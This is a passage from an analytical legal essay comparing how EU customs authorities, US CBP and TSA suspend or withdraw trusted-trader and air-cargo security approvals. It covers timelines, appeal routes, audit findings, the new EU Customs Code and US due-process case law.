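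The decision stays in force during the appeal, but the authority must put it on hold, fully or partly, if it has good reason to believe that the decision breaks customs law or that the firm might suffer irreparable damage. Seko, the American broker, failed to get a court order because it could not show irreparable harm. In the EU, a firm with a strong legal argument would not have to show such harm, but it would have to persuade customs officials that they or their colleagues had probably made a mistake.

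The Code reduces the disruption to firms in two other ways. In exceptional cases, the authority can delay a revocation by up to a year to protect the firm's legitimate interests. A manufacturer that has built its logistics around AEOC procedures might use that year to reorganise them. Losing the status also does not affect goods already under a customs procedure that depended on it, unless the firm wants it to.

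A firm whose AEO status is revoked must wait three years before reapplying. The normal wait for other customs approvals is one year, and a firm that CBP removes from CTPAT may also have to wait one year.

The rules are not entirely clear about which revocations trigger the three-year wait. Article 11 of the Delegated Regulation refers to firms that lost a status because they failed to fulfil an obligation under that status, while the guidelines apply the wait whenever the authority decides to revoke a status. A company that lost its status only because it became insolvent could argue that it had broken no obligation and should be able to reapply as soon as its finances recover.

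### Losing one form and keeping the other

Under Article 30 of the same European Commission regulation, a firm that holds both AEOC (customs simplifications) and AEOS (security and safety) does not automatically lose both because of a problem with one. It loses only AEOC if it falls short on professional competence, which only AEOC requires, and only AEOS if it falls short on security standards.

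So a firm with a broken warehouse lock loses its lighter security controls but can keep using simplified customs procedures. This is reasonable, because a broken lock is weak evidence that the firm fills in its declarations incorrectly. A firm that fails a condition that both forms of AEO status require, such as a clean compliance record, can expect to lose both.

When customs authorities suspend a firm's AEO status, they must also suspend any decision that relied on the status or on the condition the firm failed. For example, a firm that loses AEOC over bad records would also lose its approval for centralised clearance, which lets it handle its customs declarations through one office. A firm that loses a smaller approval does not automatically lose its AEO status.

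Agencia Tributaria's guidelines describe similar rules for revocation.

### One lapse, two timelines

Suppose customs officers visit a warehouse near Antwerp on 1 March 2027 whose operator holds both AEOC and AEOS status. The officers find a broken lock on the loading bay, and staff have stopped recording who comes in. In the ordinary case, there is no sign that an intruder has used the door. In the urgent case, the officers also find a firebomb in a crate about to go onto a ship.

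| Date in 2027 | Ordinary case | Urgent case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Officers find the faults | Officers find the faults and the firebomb. The authority suspends AEOS that day, without a hearing |
| 8 March | The firm receives a letter with the authority's grounds | The investigation continues |
| 24 March | The firm is preparing its answer | The firm receives a letter saying that the authority intends to revoke AEOS |
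| 31 March | | The 30-day limit would end the suspension, but the authority extends it because it plans to revoke |
| 7 April | Last day to answer. The firm admits the faults and asks for six weeks to install a badge system | |
| 12 April | The firm receives the decision suspending AEOS | |
| 23 April | | Last day to answer the proposed revocation |
| 28 April | | The firm receives the decision revoking AEOS |
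| 24 May | The firm finishes the badge system | |
| 23 June | Last day for the authority to check the work and restore AEOS | |

In the ordinary case, the firm keeps its AEOS for six weeks after the visit and then has it suspended for at most 72 days. It could have avoided suspension by mending the lock and restarting its records before 7 April. The badge system takes the longest, so a firm with only simple faults may never be suspended.

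In the urgent case the firm loses AEOS on the first day but still gets a hearing before revocation. The authority could skip the hearing in March because the firebomb required immediate action. By April the suspension has already removed much of the danger, so the authority would find it hard to argue that revocation is too urgent for a hearing. After 28 April the firm cannot apply for AEOS again until late April 2030.

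The firm keeps AEOC throughout both cases. That would change if the authority suspected the firm's customs manager of helping to smuggle in the firebomb. The firm might then have failed the compliance condition that both forms of AEO status share, and the 31 March limit would no longer apply. If the investigation lasted until March 2029 and ended in revocation, the firm could not reapply until March 2032, five years after the visit, because its two years under suspension would not count towards the three-year wait.

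If the ordinary firm failed to install the badge system, the authority could move from suspension to revocation. Under the guidelines, it need not hear the firm again if it already did so before the suspension. That is fair enough if the issue is still the open loading bay, but it would be harder to defend if the authority had a new complaint, such as forged entry records, that the firm had never had a chance to answer.

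### What the EU's auditors found

The European Court of Auditors examined AEO status in its Special Report 13/2023. According to the European Commission's reply, the auditors found that the rules were generally robust and that the member states they visited had sound systems for granting the status. The auditors were less satisfied with what happened after the status was granted.

Member states must record every reassessment, suspension and revocation in a shared EU database, the Economic Operators System. The auditors found that member states did not do this consistently, so the database could not produce accurate figures. GAO had a similar problem with CBP's records, though it could still make a rough estimate from them. Without a reliable count of EU suspensions, it is hard to tell how often authorities use these powers or whether their use varies widely between countries.

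The auditors also asked the Commission to explain what "serious and repeated infringements" means, since the same test determines whether the 30-day limit applies. If one authority treats three late declarations as repeated infringements and another does not, the same conduct could lead to an open-ended suspension in the first country but a suspension of at most 30 days in the second.

A customs authority could ask a counterpart elsewhere in the EU whether a firm met the conditions, but the counterpart did not have to reply. An authority in Poland could therefore approve a firm, or let it keep its status, without learning that the firm's warehouse in Portugal had serious problems. The auditors recommended making replies compulsory and coordinating checks on firms with premises in more than one member state.

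The Commission accepted all the recommendations, which had a target date of 2025. It promised to address the meaning of serious infringements in guidance, and to address compulsory replies in the customs reform. It also said it had checked data quality since 2021 and told member states what to correct. But it cautioned that member states were responsible for recording suspensions and coordinating checks, so it could monitor this work but not guarantee results.

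### What the new Customs Code changes

The new Code entered into force on 20 September 2026, the day after its publication, and most of it applies from 20 September 2027. The Commission's existing detailed rules stay in force until the Commission replaces them, so a firm that receives a letter in October 2027 will probably still have 30 days to answer. The Code does not set this deadline, and the Commission can change it.

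The new Code keeps the basic procedure for AEOs. It raises the standard a little by requiring a clean record on other laws that customs authorities apply, such as product safety rules. Authorities must check each AEO in depth, including a site visit, at least every three years. They must also send information about their monitoring to the EU Customs Authority, a new agency in Lille. This could help with the gaps the auditors found.

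The bigger change is a new status, *Trust and Check*, for traders that let customs authorities see their electronic records almost in real time. In return, these traders can get benefits that AEOs do not, such as carrying out certain controls and releasing their own goods on behalf of customs. The self-release provisions apply from July 2028. The new status makes customs more like aviation security, and it makes trusting the wrong trader more dangerous.

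#### Who can make a member state act

Trust and Check status is valid across the EU, so one lenient member state could let unsafe goods into the whole EU. To address this risk, the new Code divides the power to intervene.

If, for example, German officers doubt that a trader based in Ireland still deserves its Trust and Check status, the EU Customs Authority can check the trader together with the Irish and German authorities. It sends the results to them and to the Commission, and it may recommend that Ireland suspend or revoke the status. Ireland must report what it has done "without undue delay". If Ireland does not report, or does too little, the Commission can adopt a decision requiring it to suspend or revoke the status by a certain date.

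Member states insisted on keeping the power to make the formal decision. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency debriefing on the outcome of the trilogue* (2026), a note on the final negotiations with the European Parliament, presents the deal as preserving the principle that a member state always decides. This is true in that Ireland would issue the decision and the trader would appeal there, but Ireland would have little choice by then. The Code's article refers to the Commission "requesting" that a member state act, while its introduction refers to "requiring" it, which seems closer to what the negotiators agreed.

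Ireland would normally have to hear the trader before suspending its status, but the trader could hardly change the outcome if the Commission had already told Ireland what to do. Elsewhere in the Code, the Commission must hear the holder of a binding ruling on how to classify goods before asking a member state to revoke that ruling. The article on Trust and Check doesn't require such a hearing, though general EU law on the right to be heard may fill the gap.

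The process may also be slow. It has no fixed deadline until the Commission sets one, and neither the Commission nor the agency can suspend a trader in an emergency. If the German officers found explosives in the trader's goods, they could stop those goods, but the trader would keep its status until Ireland acted. The mechanism also covers only Trust and Check traders. National authorities still control AEO status, even though it too is valid throughout the EU.

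The Code gives national authorities less room to be lenient. They must suspend a Trust and Check trader if it is involved in fraud connected with its business or if they learn that it has broken other relevant laws on imported goods, such as product safety rules. Read literally, the second condition would require suspension over a single batch of toys with the wrong warning label. The article does not distinguish between minor and serious breaches or set a length for the suspension, so authorities may soften the rule by making some suspensions very short.

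Customs authorities can also suspend the AEO status of a trader that has done nothing wrong. If a trader changes owners or moves to another member state, the authority may suspend its status while checking whether it still qualifies. A trader planning a merger would benefit from talking to customs first.

#### Online sellers that keep breaking the rules

Some firms sell goods from outside the EU directly to EU customers, which the new Code calls *distance sales*. Under Article 276, if customs authorities find that such a firm systematically breaks customs rules, they must suspend, revoke or annul any AEO or Trust and Check status it holds.

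The seller must also pay a penalty of 1 to 4 percent of the value of the goods it imported into the EU in the previous 12 months. On €200 million of imports, that is €2 million to €8 million. A second systematic infringement within six months of the first penalty raises the range to 3 to 6 percent, or €6 million to €12 million if imports stay the same. If a third follows within six months of the second, the authorities may also temporarily restrict access to the seller's website. Customs authorities will classify the seller as high-risk after the first penalty, so they will inspect it more often than an ordinary trader, instead of less often as before.

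The rule requires authorities to act, but they can choose how severely. One might suspend a seller's status for a few weeks, while another might revoke it, which could bar the seller from the status for three years.

The new Code's definition of "systematic" allows for differences in shipping volume, a problem CBP still has to solve. A seller meets the definition if, in a calendar month, customs carries out a substantial number of checks on it and finds violations in a representative number of them. A seller with 20 failures in 5,000 checks would probably not meet it, while one with 20 failures in 50 checks might. But a small seller may never face enough checks in one month to meet the definition, even if it fails all of them.

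The Commission has to set the numbers, taking into account the volume of sales and the seriousness of the violations. It has until 1 March 2028, more than five months after the rule starts to apply, so authorities may be unable to use the rule at first.

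## How aviation security authorities withdraw approval

Unlike customs authorities, aviation authorities often cannot rely on extra inspections while a suspect firm prepares its answer. TSA still lets most cargo firms answer before it withdraws approval, but it gives them only 15 days. A firm that loses normally has to stay closed while it appeals.

### Fifteen days to answer

TSA's procedure is in a single section of the federal regulations, 49 CFR 1540.301. The current text is on eCFR, the government's online edition. The procedure applies to any firm with a *security programme* that TSA has approved or accepted. This document lists the measures the firm must carry out, such as how it checks its shippers and whom it lets near the cargo. Freight forwarders and cargo screening facilities both need one.

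TSA may withdraw a firm's approval if it determines that continued operation is "contrary to security and the public interest". The section does not define this phrase or list the violations that would meet the test. TSA might apply it to a forwarder that falsified its records, or to one that trained its staff a month late. CBP's rules for examination stations, by contrast, list the grounds for withdrawal.

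Suppose TSA inspectors conclude that a Chicago forwarder has been giving airlines cargo from shippers it never checked. The forwarder receives a notice of proposed withdrawal on 1 March 2027, setting out the facts, the charges and the law behind them. It has until 16 March to reply in writing and can keep operating in the meantime. Its reply might show that it did check the shippers but filed the forms under the wrong address.

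A designated TSA official then considers the reply, along with any other information TSA has, and either withdraws approval or rescinds the notice. The official has no deadline, so the forwarder keeps operating, with any security gaps still open, for as long as the decision takes.

A withdrawal takes effect when the forwarder receives it or 15 days after TSA serves it, whichever comes first. For certified mail, the date of service is normally the date of posting, so a forwarder cannot delay the withdrawal for long by not collecting the letter.

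The forwarder then has 15 days to petition TSA to reconsider. The official passes the petition to the head of TSA ("Assistant Secretary" in the regulation, an older title). The head has 15 days from receiving the petition to affirm the withdrawal or order the official to rescind it.

A petition does not stay the withdrawal. The forwarder can ask for a stay, but only from the official who decided that its operation is contrary to security. To get one, it would probably need to present new evidence or show that it had fixed a problem since the decision.

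If the forwarder receives the withdrawal on 1 April and petitions on 16 April, and the official forwards the petition on 20 April, TSA's head must decide by 5 May. By then the forwarder will have been closed for 34 days. Petitioning on the first day would save about two weeks. But the official has no deadline for forwarding the petition, and TSA can extend its own time limits for good cause. The forwarder can also get an extension for good cause if its request reaches TSA at least two days before the deadline.

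The TSA head's decision is final within the agency, but the forwarder can then ask a federal appeals court to change the order or set it aside. The board that runs Spokane's airport went to a federal appeals court after TSA refused to reconsider an emergency order on cybersecurity, according to the court's opinion on FindLaw.

### More process for a fine

The process is entirely in writing until it reaches the appeals court. Before then, the section gives the firm no right to an oral hearing, to question witnesses or to put its case to a judge.

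A firm that faces a fine gets much more procedural protection. According to TSA's *Final Decision and Order*, Alaska Airlines accepted six shipments in Houston for passenger flights in August 2014. The airline had registered the companies that ordered the transport and would receive the cargo, because it considered them the shippers. TSA considered the shippers to be the Houston companies that had handed over the cargo. Nobody had registered those companies, and TSA sought a fine of $108,000.

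The airline got a four-day hearing before an administrative law judge in September 2016. In May 2018, the judge found that it had broken the rules but cut the fine to $30,000. The airline then appealed within TSA, which upheld part of the judge's decision and reversed part. The judge's decision came almost four years after the flights, whereas the Chicago forwarder could lose its business a month after its first letter.

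Authorities have good reason to withdraw approval faster than they impose fines, because a withdrawal is supposed to prevent something that might happen next week, while a fine punishes something that has already happened. That does not explain why the forwarder gets no oral hearing after it has closed. By then it can't hand over any more cargo, so a hearing within a few weeks would add little risk.

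### Emergency withdrawal

TSA can skip the notice if it finds that an aviation security emergency requires immediate action and makes the normal procedure contrary to the public interest. The withdrawal then takes effect on the day the firm receives it. TSA must briefly state the facts, charges and law in the withdrawal. The firm can petition within 15 days, and TSA's head has 15 days to decide, as in an ordinary case.

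If a warehouse's staff were passing off unscreened boxes as screened, TSA could hand-deliver a notice withdrawing the warehouse's approval that same afternoon, and the warehouse's first chance to explain would be in its petition.

The firm is normally closed during its petition under both procedures, so they differ less than their names suggest. In an emergency, the firm loses the 15 days to reply, the time TSA would have spent considering the reply, and one of its two chances to argue. This loss matters most to a firm that TSA has confused with another or accused because of a faulty test, since it could have corrected the mistake before closing.

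An emergency withdrawal also has no end date. Unlike the EU's AEO rules, section 1540.301 doesn't provide for suspension. If the firm doesn't petition, the withdrawal stands, and TSA never has to show that the emergency lasted longer than a day.

### Steps short of withdrawal

TSA also has milder tools than withdrawing approval. The scale in its Action Plan Program (TSA, 2019) starts with counselling, moves through warning notices and letters of correction, action plans and fines, and ends with withdrawal of approval.

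Under an action plan, a firm agrees to fix the cause of a fault instead of paying a fine. If TSA discovers the fault, the firm has up to 14 business days to investigate, then meets with TSA to negotiate the repairs. If the firm reports the fault itself, it has seven business days after TSA acknowledges the report to send a fuller account. Once TSA has confirmed the repairs, it closes the matter with a letter of correction, which does not count as a formal violation. The letter stays in the firm's compliance history for five years, however, and TSA may use that history to justify tougher action next time.

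This resembles the promise that CTPAT members received in 2013 about breaches they report themselves. But firms generally cannot use action plans if they broke the rules deliberately or flagrantly, or committed fraud or another crime. TSA also has the most reason to shut down these firms, so a firm facing withdrawal may never have had the chance to negotiate a plan.

TSA can also change a firm's security programme, for example by requiring a second employee to check every shipment. The rules for screening facilities, republished in full on the website CustomsMobile, give the facility at least 30 days to comment on a proposed change. An adopted change takes effect at least 30 days after the facility receives notice. The facility can petition TSA to reconsider no later than 15 days before that date, which puts the change on hold while TSA does so. The same rules apply to forwarders.

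Petitioning lets a warehouse postpone an order to add a second check but not an order to close, even though closing does the firm far more harm. TSA probably reasons that it can tolerate the old rules for another month because it still trusts a firm whose programme it is amending.

In an emergency, TSA can amend a programme immediately, without a stay. TSA might be able to use this power in place of the missing power to suspend. For example, it could order a warehouse it has doubts about to send all its cargo elsewhere for screening at once. This would protect flights and let the warehouse keep its approval and some of its business. The rules on emergency amendments seem broad enough to allow this, though TSA does not appear to have described using them this way.

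### Coming back after a withdrawal

A forwarder or screening facility that loses its approval must wait a year before TSA will approve it again, unless TSA makes an exception.

The rules in TSA's *Indirect Air Carrier Security* make it harder for the owner of a closed forwarder to avoid the wait by starting a new company. Every owner, partner, director and officer of the new company must declare in a signed statement whether they held such a position in a forwarder that lost its approval. An owner here is anyone with at least 25 percent of the votes, and family members count as one person, so three siblings with 10 percent each would all have to be identified.

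Signing such a statement does not automatically bar anyone. The one-year wait applies only to an applicant that held the withdrawn programme, so a new company does not have to wait. But the statement gives TSA warning, and TSA can still refuse the company if it finds that approval would be contrary to security and the public interest. At a screening facility, only the senior manager or representative in charge has to sign, so an investor behind a failed facility could open another under a new manager without signing anything.

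A firm can also lose certification for a screening facility without doing anything wrong. TSA certifies a particular building, so if the facility moves, TSA withdraws the old certification and checks the new site from scratch. A simple count of withdrawals could therefore include both firms that moved and firms that failed inspections.

TSA can also end an approval by refusing to renew it. A forwarder that applies for renewal on time keeps its approval until TSA denies the application. The renewal rules do not include the notice and 15-day reply period that come before a withdrawal, although TSA expects appeals from rejected applicants.

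Until 2024, forwarders had to renew their approval every year, so TSA never had to wait more than a year to refuse renewal. TSA extended the approval period to three years, effective 11 March 2024. An airline pilots' association objected, partly because forwarders' staff change so often. TSA replied that it would still inspect every forwarder at least once a year, with one comprehensive and two targeted inspections in each three-year period, and that it could withdraw approval. That power now matters more, because a forwarder that starts neglecting security requirements just after renewal could otherwise keep its approval for almost three years.

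### Known shippers have no hearing of their own

A known shipper that loses its place on the list gets no hearing under section 1540.301, because the section protects firms with security programmes and a shipper is only a customer of such a firm. Nearly all known shippers are companies, according to TSA's privacy assessment *Air Cargo Security Requirements*.

A forwarder visits or otherwise checks the shipper and enters its name and address in a TSA database, the Known Shipper Management System. A company with three factories needs an entry for each. TSA also pays a contractor to vet the businesses listed. The forwarder must send corrections when a shipper's details change.

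The public rules require forwarders to determine a shipper's "validity and integrity", but do not provide for notice or appeal if the shipper fails. Any such procedure would be in the security programmes, which shippers generally cannot read. A furniture maker might not learn that it had lost its status until its forwarder refused a shipment.

The furniture maker's best remedy is probably to ask the forwarder to correct a wrong address, or to ask another forwarder to validate it. That should work if the first forwarder made a clerical mistake, but not if TSA's own vetting flagged the company, because every forwarder uses the same database. The furniture maker would then depend on TSA to tell it why, and the public rules don't require TSA to do so.

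*Air Cargo Security Requirements* (2024), TSA's estimate of the paperwork its rules create, allows for 800,000 electronic entries a year. Individual hearings are difficult at that scale. A short notice with a way to report errors would be much cheaper and would deal with wrong addresses and mistaken identities.

### Two tracks for repair stations

Aircraft repair stations get much longer to fix ordinary faults. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation safety regulator, certifies the stations, but TSA checks their security, so both agencies have a part in taking a certificate away. CustomsMobile's *Notification of security deficiencies; suspension of certificate and review process* sets out the rules.

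If TSA finds a security deficiency, such as a gate that anyone can open, it notifies the station and the FAA in writing. Within 45 days of receiving the notice, the station must explain in English how it has corrected the problem, and it must complete the correction within 90 days of receiving the notice. If the station misses the 90-day limit, or TSA finds its corrections inadequate, TSA tells the FAA that it must suspend the station's certificate. The suspension lasts until TSA determines that the station has fixed the problem.

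The other track applies to a station that poses an immediate risk to security. TSA notifies the station and the FAA that the certificate must be revoked, and the station gets no time to correct the problem and no chance to reply first. A station whose night manager was helping someone tamper with aircraft would presumably qualify, but the rules do not define an immediate risk.

A station has 20 days to petition against a suspension or revocation. The petition does not automatically stay the decision, though the station can ask TSA to have the FAA stay it. TSA must decide within 15 days. TSA's head reviews revocations, while a designated official, who may be the same person who ordered the suspension, reviews suspensions. A station that loses can go to the federal appeals court.

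| | Cargo firm, ordinary | Cargo firm, emergency | Repair station, deficiency | Repair station, immediate risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loss | 15 days to reply | Nothing | 45 days to explain, 90 to correct | Nothing |
| What it loses | TSA approval | TSA approval | FAA certificate, until TSA is satisfied | FAA certificate |
| Time to petition | 15 days | 15 days | 20 days | 20 days |
| Who decides | Head of TSA | Head of TSA | Designated official | Head of TSA |
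| Time to decide | 15 days | 15 days | 15 days | 15 days |
| Automatic stay | No | No | No | No |

The FAA formally controls the certificate but has little to decide under TSA's rules. TSA notifies the FAA that the certificate "must be" suspended or revoked, and a station that wants to argue about security has to petition TSA. This resembles the EU's new Customs Code, under which Ireland would issue a suspension that the Commission had already required.

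The long correction period is generous, since TSA gives a forwarder 15 days to reply and no fixed time to correct problems. A repair station may get longer because it has more to lose. Its certificate covers all its repair work, so a faulty gate could close a business that repairs aircraft well. The danger may also be less immediate than with a forwarder, which can send cargo to dozens of flights in a day. An aircraft that has been tampered with is still at least as dangerous as a tampered parcel, but TSA can use the faster track if it suspects tampering.

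### Withdrawal in the EU

Chapter 6 of Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998 covers regulated agents, which secure other firms' cargo, and known consignors, which secure their own. Under the text as adopted in 2015, a national aviation authority must withdraw a firm's status for a site if the authority is no longer satisfied that the firm complies with EU aviation security rules there. A forwarder could therefore lose its status at one site and keep it at another.

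TSA may leave a firm's approval in place even after finding serious faults, whereas an EU authority must act once it is no longer satisfied with the firm. The difference is smaller in practice, because the EU authority decides for itself whether it is satisfied. A lenient authority could accept a firm's promise to repair a broken fence, for example, and let it keep its status.

After withdrawing approval, the authority must make sure the change appears in the *Union database on supply chain security* immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest. The database lists approved agents and consignors throughout the EU, and airlines and other agents consult it when deciding whether to accept cargo as secure. Member states recognise each other's approvals, so an airline in Warsaw may rely on a check by the French authority. The 24 hours run from the withdrawal, so the limit does not affect how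 long the authority takes to decide, which could be weeks.

Chapter 6 gives these firms no fixed notice period, time to reply or route of appeal. These come from national law and general EU law on the right to be heard. In Germany, for example, a firm can generally object to an administrative decision within a month, and its objection normally keeps the decision from taking effect. But the authority can order immediate effect in the public interest, and the firm must then ask a court to suspend the decision again. An aviation authority usually has a strong argument for immediate effect, so a German forwarder, like an American one, may be closed during its appeal. The German forwarder can at least ask a court for a suspension straight away, whereas the American one must first ask TSA.

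### The few published cases

TSA's withdrawal of approval from Professional Export Services, a forwarder in Eagan, Minnesota, is one of the few on public record. According to Government Technology's *TSA Revokes Air Cargo Security Program Approval*, TSA found that the company had given passenger airlines at least 48 shipments from unknown shippers. TSA also found that it had failed to train staff who handled air cargo and had not given its contractors the security information they needed. The article is undated, but it quotes Robert Jamison as a deputy head of TSA, which suggests it dates from the mid-2000s.

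TSA told passenger airlines across the country not to accept the forwarder's cargo. An airline that accepted cargo from an unapproved forwarder risked a fine of up to $25,000 per violation, so TSA could enforce the withdrawal without having inspectors watch the forwarder's loading bay. The EU's database serves a similar purpose.

In the preceding months, TSA had also revoked the approval of J.H World Express in Los Angeles and Inter-Shipping Corporation in Miami, and had refused to re-approve Aramex International Courier, which operated in New York and the Washington area. The article gives no reasons for these decisions. It also doesn't say whether Professional Export Services had a chance to reply, or when TSA first learned of the 48 shipments, so readers can't tell whether TSA acted within days or let the violations build up for a year.

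The case suggests roughly where TSA drew the line. TSA fined Alaska Airlines, which also carried cargo from unknown shippers but accepted only six such shipments, after trying to register the shippers. Section 1540.301 would in principle also allow TSA to withdraw an airline's security programme. Doing so would ground a major carrier, so the threat is hardly credible against an airline of that size, though it is more serious for a small forwarder.

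TSA does not appear to publish a regular count of withdrawals, and its paperwork estimates are a poor substitute. TSA expected about 33 forwarders a year to appeal over rejected or incomplete applications for renewal, about 1 percent of 3,341 renewals. That estimate assumed that forwarders still renewed every year, so the current number may be lower. It also leaves out firms that lost their approval between renewals and those that did not appeal.

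TSA also estimated that 257 forwarders, or about 7 percent, would leave the programme in 2022. Most of them may have closed or stopped shipping by air, so the figure is useful mainly as a rough ceiling on how many had their approval withdrawn. That number could be five or a hundred a year.

No EU-wide count appears to be public either. Nobody outside the aviation authorities can make even a rough estimate for air cargo like the one GAO made for CTPAT.

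### What secrecy hides

Much of the missing information is *sensitive security information*, a legal category for material from security work that TSA keeps from the public because its release would harm transport security, reveal trade secrets or unjustifiably invade someone's privacy. Firms may show their security programmes only to people who need to know their contents, and must refer all other requests to TSA.

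TSA keeps security programmes secret because a smuggler who knew which boxes a warehouse opens, and how often, could hide contraband in the others. But secrecy prevents outsiders from judging whether TSA treats firms fairly. If TSA announces that a forwarder broke its security programme, a journalist or rival forwarder usually cannot compare the forwarder's conduct with the programme's text.

The Alaska Airlines dispute was largely about the word "originating" in the non-public programme's definition of a shipper. TSA, the airline and the judge each read the word differently, and the airline argued that it had not had fair notice of TSA's reading. The public knows about the disagreement because the airline fought the fine and TSA published its decision. If a forwarder loses its approval over a similar disagreement and cannot afford to go to court, there may be no public record of the disputed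 word.

TSA will not give an accused repair station classified information and reserves the right to withhold other protected material. If TSA's case rests on an informant, the station may be told that TSA considers it an immediate risk, but not who the informant is or what they saw. The station then has 20 days to respond.

None of this prevents TSA from reporting each year how many withdrawals it proposed, how many it dropped after a reply, how many it made as emergencies and how many petitions succeeded. Without revealing how anyone screens cargo, those totals would show whether TSA ever changes its mind after a firm's 15-day reply, and how often a firm closed in an emergency turned out to have done nothing wrong.

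## When the law requires a hearing before trust is withdrawn

A firm that gets too little notice under an agency's own rules can ask a court for more. In the United States it would usually cite the Fifth Amendment, which bars the federal government from taking liberty or property "without due process of law", or the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how agencies must act. In the EU it can cite a general right to be heard. A forwarder that TSA has closed has a good chance of qualifying for the US protections, but an importer that CBP removes from CTPAT may not qualify for either.

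### Whether the Constitution protects a voluntary status

A state university in Wisconsin hired David Roth to teach for one year, then chose not to rehire him and gave him no reasons or hearing. The Supreme Court held in *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972) that he had no right to either. A person has a property interest in a government benefit only if they have a "legitimate claim of entitlement" to it, and state law left rehiring to the university's discretion.

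Whether the holder has a protected interest depends largely on how Congress or the agency wrote the rules. The holder probably has one if officials must leave the benefit in place unless they prove misconduct, but probably not if they can give or refuse it as they see fit.

CTPAT is closer to the second kind because its benefits are discretionary. The statute caps how far CBP can lower a member's risk score but sets no minimum, so even a member that meets every requirement can't demand a particular score. An importer could argue that meeting every requirement entitles it to stay, because CBP may deny benefits only to a member that fails one. Congress's instruction that CBP give members "appropriate protections" adds little to this argument, because a promise of procedure does not normally create property by itself. Even without a property interest, the importer could ask a court to enforce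 the statute.

In *Roberts v. Napolitano* (2011), a traveller challenged the refusal of an application for Global Entry, CBP's programme of faster checks for vetted travellers. A federal court in Washington dismissed the challenge because Congress had left the decision to the agency. A member that loses its status has a better argument than a rejected applicant. Seko, the suspended customs broker, might have tested that argument if it had not dropped its case.

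A permission to operate is much better protected. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that a state could not suspend a driver's licence without due process, because the holder may need it to earn a living. A freight forwarder needs TSA's approval for the same reason. A court would probably treat that approval as protected, even if TSA argued that its rules let it withdraw approval whenever the public interest requires.

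### The reputational route

A firm that has no property interest in its status can try to show that the government has damaged both its reputation and its legal position. Lawyers call this argument *stigma-plus*, and it goes back to *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), in which a police chief had posted notices in a town's liquor shops forbidding sales to a named woman. The notices shamed her and took away a right that other residents had, so the Supreme Court held that she should have had a hearing. Five years later, in *Paul v. Davis*, the Court held that damage to reputation alone is not enough.

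Two Chinese companies tried this route in August 2026, after the Defense Department listed them as "Chinese military companies". Judge Garcia wrote both opinions for the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), a maker of laser sensors won because the listing hurt its reputation and automatically barred it from certain government contracts, grants and loans. The government objected that Hesai had not identified any contract it wanted, but the court held that it didn't need to, because the exclusion itself was the loss.

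The drone maker DJI had lost four days earlier, in Garcia's opinion in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026). Its lawyers had not properly argued the automatic exclusion, only that the stigma largely shut DJI out of its trade, which is a second way to meet the test. DJI had lost major customers, but by its own account it was still the market leader. Being on the same list therefore gave Hesai a right to a hearing but not DJI, partly because of what each company's lawyers argued in their briefs.

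Neither version fits a firm that loses a convenience. The Canadian trucker that CBP suspended for nine days lost potential customers, as DJI did, but stayed in business. The automatic-exclusion version fits even less well, because it protects rights that everybody has, and an importer removed from CTPAT is again treated like everybody else. The importer would have a stronger case if another law relied on the status, for example by letting only CTPAT members bid for military shipping contracts.

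A foreign company may also have no due-process rights in the United States if it lacks enough of a presence there. If a Mexican factory in CTPAT has no link to the United States except the goods it sends there, its claim might fail before a court considered the legal weight of its trusted status.

A firm that loses its due process claim can still challenge the evidence. DJI did so with some success. The court sent its case back over whether the unclassified record supported the finding that DJI contributed to China's defence industry. Another listed company, WuXi AppTec, had won a preliminary injunction a week earlier. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) reports that the judge found all three of the government's reasons factually deficient.

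### How much process a firm is due

If a firm has a protected interest, a court decides what procedure it should have had by using the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The court weighs three things:

- the private interest that the government's action affects
- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how much another safeguard would reduce that risk
- the government's interest, including the cost and burden of the extra safeguard

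The case concerned a man whose disability benefits the government had stopped after an exchange of papers. The Supreme Court held that he was not entitled to an oral hearing before the benefits stopped. Officials relied mostly on medical reports, which they could assess without hearing him in person, and he could have a full hearing later.

Suppose CBP finds a broken seal on a trailer and wants to suspend the carrier's access to the fast lane. Suppose also that a court treats this access as protected, which is a generous assumption. The carrier's interest is modest because its trucks can still cross the border in the ordinary lanes. The risk of a mistake is considerable because the seal could have broken at the factory, on the road or in another company's yard. The carrier might settle the matter with one photograph, so a short written exchange would prevent many mistakes, and an oral hearing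 would add little. CBP would also lose little by waiting a few days, because it can search the carrier's trucks in the meantime.

On these facts, the carrier should get a letter or an email and perhaps a few days to answer. The balance would change if CBP suspected the carrier's own dispatcher of smuggling, because a warning could lead the dispatcher to destroy records or move the drugs to another company's truck.

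A cargo screening facility has much more to lose. If it screens only other firms' goods, losing trusted status closes it, and its staff and customers may be gone by the time it wins an appeal. The risk of a mistake depends on the accusation. An inspector can easily misread a training log but is less likely to be wrong about seeing staff pass boxes unscreened.

The government has a strong interest in preventing a bomb on an aircraft, which would do far more harm than closing a warehouse. A court should still ask how much closing the warehouse immediately would reduce that danger. If TSA can send the warehouse's cargo elsewhere for screening that evening, it has already dealt with most of the danger and can hear the firm before closing the warehouse.

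TSA's ordinary procedure, which allows 15 days for a written reply, would probably pass this test. A facility could argue for an oral hearing if its case depended on whether an inspector or a guard was telling the truth, because that is hard to judge from written submissions. If TSA acted without notice in an emergency, the dispute would be more about how soon it heard the facility afterwards than about the lack of notice.

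### Suspending first and hearing the firm soon after

The Supreme Court has allowed authorities to suspend a licence before a full hearing if they have good grounds and the hearing follows promptly. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York's racing authority suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. The Court accepted that the test justified an immediate suspension but held that the lack of a prompt hearing violated due process. State law set no date for the hearing and gave the authority up to 30 days afterwards to decide, so the trainer could have served the whole suspension before learning whether he deserved it.

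The government won in *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988). A federal bank regulator had suspended a bank's president after a grand jury indicted him for making false statements. He could get a hearing within 30 days of asking for one and a decision within 60 days after that. The Court considered how much the delay hurt him, why the government needed the time and how likely the suspension was to be a mistake. It found the process fast enough, partly because the grand jury, an independent body, had already found probable cause.

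These cases do not establish a 90-day rule. An authority acting on an indictment has more reason to think it is right than one acting on an anonymous call, so it can justify a longer wait. CBP's probable-cause rule for examination stations follows similar logic.

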